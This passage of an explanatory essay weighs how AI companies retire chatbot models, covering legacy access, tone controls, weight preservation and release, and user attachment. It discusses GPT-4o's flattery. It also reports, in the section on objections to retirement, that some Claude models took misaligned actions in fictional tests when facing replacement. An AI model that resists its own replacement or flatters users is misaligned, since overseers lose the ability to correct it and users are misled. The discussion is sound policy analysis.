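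Some governments now regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators to make clear that users are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, but neither duty stops a company from changing a companion. The December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like AI services came closer to regulating such changes, because it required measures such as advance notice or a public statement when a provider took functions offline. Under a rule like that, Luka could still have removed erotic roleplay from Replika but would have had to announce the change.

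### A fixed rule for retirement

Blake reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's rule is generally to retire models two generations back. With this rule, people can know what to expect before they become attached. It may also make a retirement feel less like an attack on one model and its users, which could reduce the anger about lost choice that was common in #keep4o posts.

But a period counted in model generations gives people less time when a company releases models faster. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days, by Wu's count, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol will have been there for 167. GPT-5.1, whose snapshot dates from 13 November 2025, left ChatGPT after about four months.

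Retiring models sooner should mean fewer attached users at each retirement, but more retirements. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, where attachment levels off at 1% of a million users, about 6,050 people are attached to a model after 167 days and 9,380 after 501 days. Three 167-day models in a row would cause about 18,100 losses, nearly twice as many as one 501-day model. This assumes people attach to each new model as readily as to the last, but someone who has already lost two may be more careful with the third.

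If a company replaces its models on a fast schedule, fewer people are attached to the current one at any time, so removing an unexpected fault disappoints fewer of them. This makes chatbots easier to correct, but partly by making users lose models more often.

Anthropic instead publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. A petition on Change.org, *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*, asked the company to honour the date for that model, 29 September 2026, and to give the promised 60 days' warning. Anthropic did both, giving developers notice on 30 September and retiring the model on 30 November.

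The petition also asked Anthropic to keep Sonnet 4.5 permanently available, even if only on a paid plan, and Anthropic did not. The published date also did little to help many of the people who were most upset. According to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*, the model had already disappeared from the Claude app's menu for some of them, while others still had it. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic was retiring it or the app had a bug.

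### Legacy access

Keeping the old model available is the most direct remedy for people who are attached to the model itself. Companies usually do so temporarily. ChatGPT's paying subscribers have a few extra weeks with GPT-5.6, according to Infobae. Organisations can turn on certain older models "for a limited transition period", according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers can sometimes keep using a model after its official shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

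Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company gave no end date for this access and said it would grant developers' requests liberally.

Opus 3 was an easy model to keep, because keeping it pleased users without obviously undoing a safety correction. Anthropic chose it partly because so many users and researchers loved it, and had considered it the company's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic said it was not committing to do the same for every model, and its list of retirements shows no similar exception for Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5, all of which it retired between June and November 2026. It says the cost of keeping models public rises roughly in proportion to how many it serves.

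Legacy access to a faulty model can leave it with the people it is worst for. Anyone may choose an old model for its writing, but people who like flattery have an extra reason to choose one that flatters them. The company can limit the damage by closing the old model to new users, as Luka did with Replika, or by sending risky conversations to another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Each restriction also takes away some of what attached users wanted to keep. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that even a generous offer may not fully comfort them.

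### Controls for tone and warmth

If users mainly miss the old model's style, the company can let them adjust the new model's. In November 2025 OpenAI added "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" to ChatGPT's base styles. On 19 December it added separate settings that let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI describes these settings in *Characteristics in ChatGPT* as a way to change the "vibe" while keeping the same capabilities.

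The chosen style does not affect every reply. OpenAI says that someone who selects "Friendly" and asks for computer code should get code without the usual chattiness. A saved memory, such as a past request for serious and professional replies, can also weaken the style. People who want a dependable companion may find this frustrating, although it keeps a friendly manner out of work where they don't want it.

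The controls can't help people who regard any other model as a different individual. Wu's study concludes more generally that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for the older one's users.

Warmth may also be hard to separate from the fault. Wu notes that OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Less than two months later, it let users ask for more warmth.

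These decisions are consistent if ChatGPT can sound warmer without agreeing more readily or encouraging people to depend on it. OpenAI could test this by running its sycophancy test at every warmth setting, then repeating it over long conversations, where some of GPT-4o's worst effects seem to have developed. If a setting brought the flattery back, OpenAI could remove that setting without retiring the model. Some people would probably miss the setting too, but they would still have the rest of the chatbot they knew.

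### Moving the persona and history to a successor

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved existing conversations and custom GPTs to the closest newer models, according to its help page. Users kept their chat history but were left to recreate the persona.

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends that users try newer models on the conversations that matter most to them before the old one is retired, turn on memory, and let Claude search past chats. People who can't describe what they miss can ask Claude to review their favourite conversations and write instructions for itself. Anthropic admits that these techniques "can only go so far". It published the first version of this advice after interviewing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, about its retirement. The model's requests included more support for attached users.

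The fault can return this way too. If someone's favourite conversations are the ones in which the old model took their side, the resulting instructions may lead the new model to do the same. But instructions generally change a model's behaviour less than training does, so much of the correction should survive. Before retiring the old model, the company can check this by giving the new model instructions based on conversations with the old one and measuring how much it flatters people.

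Users who teach a new model to resemble an old companion may also have to do it again soon. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, only 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had spent those weeks teaching GPT-5.1 had to start again. Sonnet 4.5's defenders had a similar problem. One post quoted by IBTimes UK described that model as a replacement for ones they had already lost, including GPT-4o.

### Keeping the weights without serving them

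A company can stop serving a model and still store its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any stated preferences, without promising to act on them. Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process. Its responses included a request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Opus 3 evidently still exists, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping the weights of all the other models.

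Storing a retired model makes it technically possible to bring it back without leaving a faulty model in use, but users can't talk to it while it is stored. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has set no date. The prospect of a model's return could make it harder for some people to move on.

One commenter on a LessWrong post, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, suggested restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently, with few of the benefits. Someone replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so running a model once a month would need very little computing power. If that is right, a company could perhaps afford to let researchers, or users who want to say goodbye, use old models occasionally.

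Some critics object to retirement for the models' sake. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that older Claude models in particular are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them anyway is disrespectful and bad for alignment. Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have morally relevant experiences, but it has a safety reason to care about the issue because, in fictional tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If the only way to address Starlight's objection were to keep serving old models, the faulty ones would stay in use too.

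### Releasing the weights

GPT-4o's supporters have also asked OpenAI to publish the model so that no company can take it away again. 量子位 traces this demand to a February 2026 petition for the weights to be released under a licence for non-commercial research. By October it had 472 signatures, compared with almost 24,000 on the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API. Most supporters seem to have wanted to keep talking to the model, but to do that with the weights, they would need suitable hardware or another company to run it, and that company could also change its prices or shut down.

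In July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, even commercially. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its August 2024 system card.

Those ratings don't settle the matter, because they came out seven months before the version the coalition wants, and none of the three categories covers flattery or emotional dependence. If the coalition means the late March update, it is asking for GG, which was itself too flattering.

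In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people who wanted to run and customise them on their own computers. But if it released GPT-4o's weights and then discovered a new harm, it could not recall them. Waiting a few years would give researchers more time to find such faults before the release.

### Urgent fixes and planned retirements

The same measure can be sensible for an outdated model and reckless for a dangerous one.

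| Measure | Urgent safety fix | Planned retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No, but explain the change immediately | Yes, in the app as well as for developers |
| Fixed retirement rule | Helps beforehand by limiting how long attachment can build | Yes |
| Legacy access | Only if the company can block the dangerous uses | Yes, with an end date |
| Tone controls | Yes, if tests show that they don't restore the fault | Yes |
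| Moving persona and history | Yes, with the same tests | Yes |
| Keeping the weights | Yes, securely | Yes |
| Releasing the weights | No | Only if the company accepts that it can never withdraw the model |

GPT-4o in August 2025 didn't clearly belong in either column. OpenAI had good reason to think it flattered people too much, but many of them also found it useful, and the evidence of serious harm was still emerging. In such a case, a company could close the old model to new users, route sensitive conversations to a safer one, and announce an end date immediately. OpenAI introduced the routing, but it left GPT-4o open to new subscribers and set no end date until January. If it had set a date in August, people could have started moving their work or their companion then, and OpenAI would have had less reason to extend access each time they protested.
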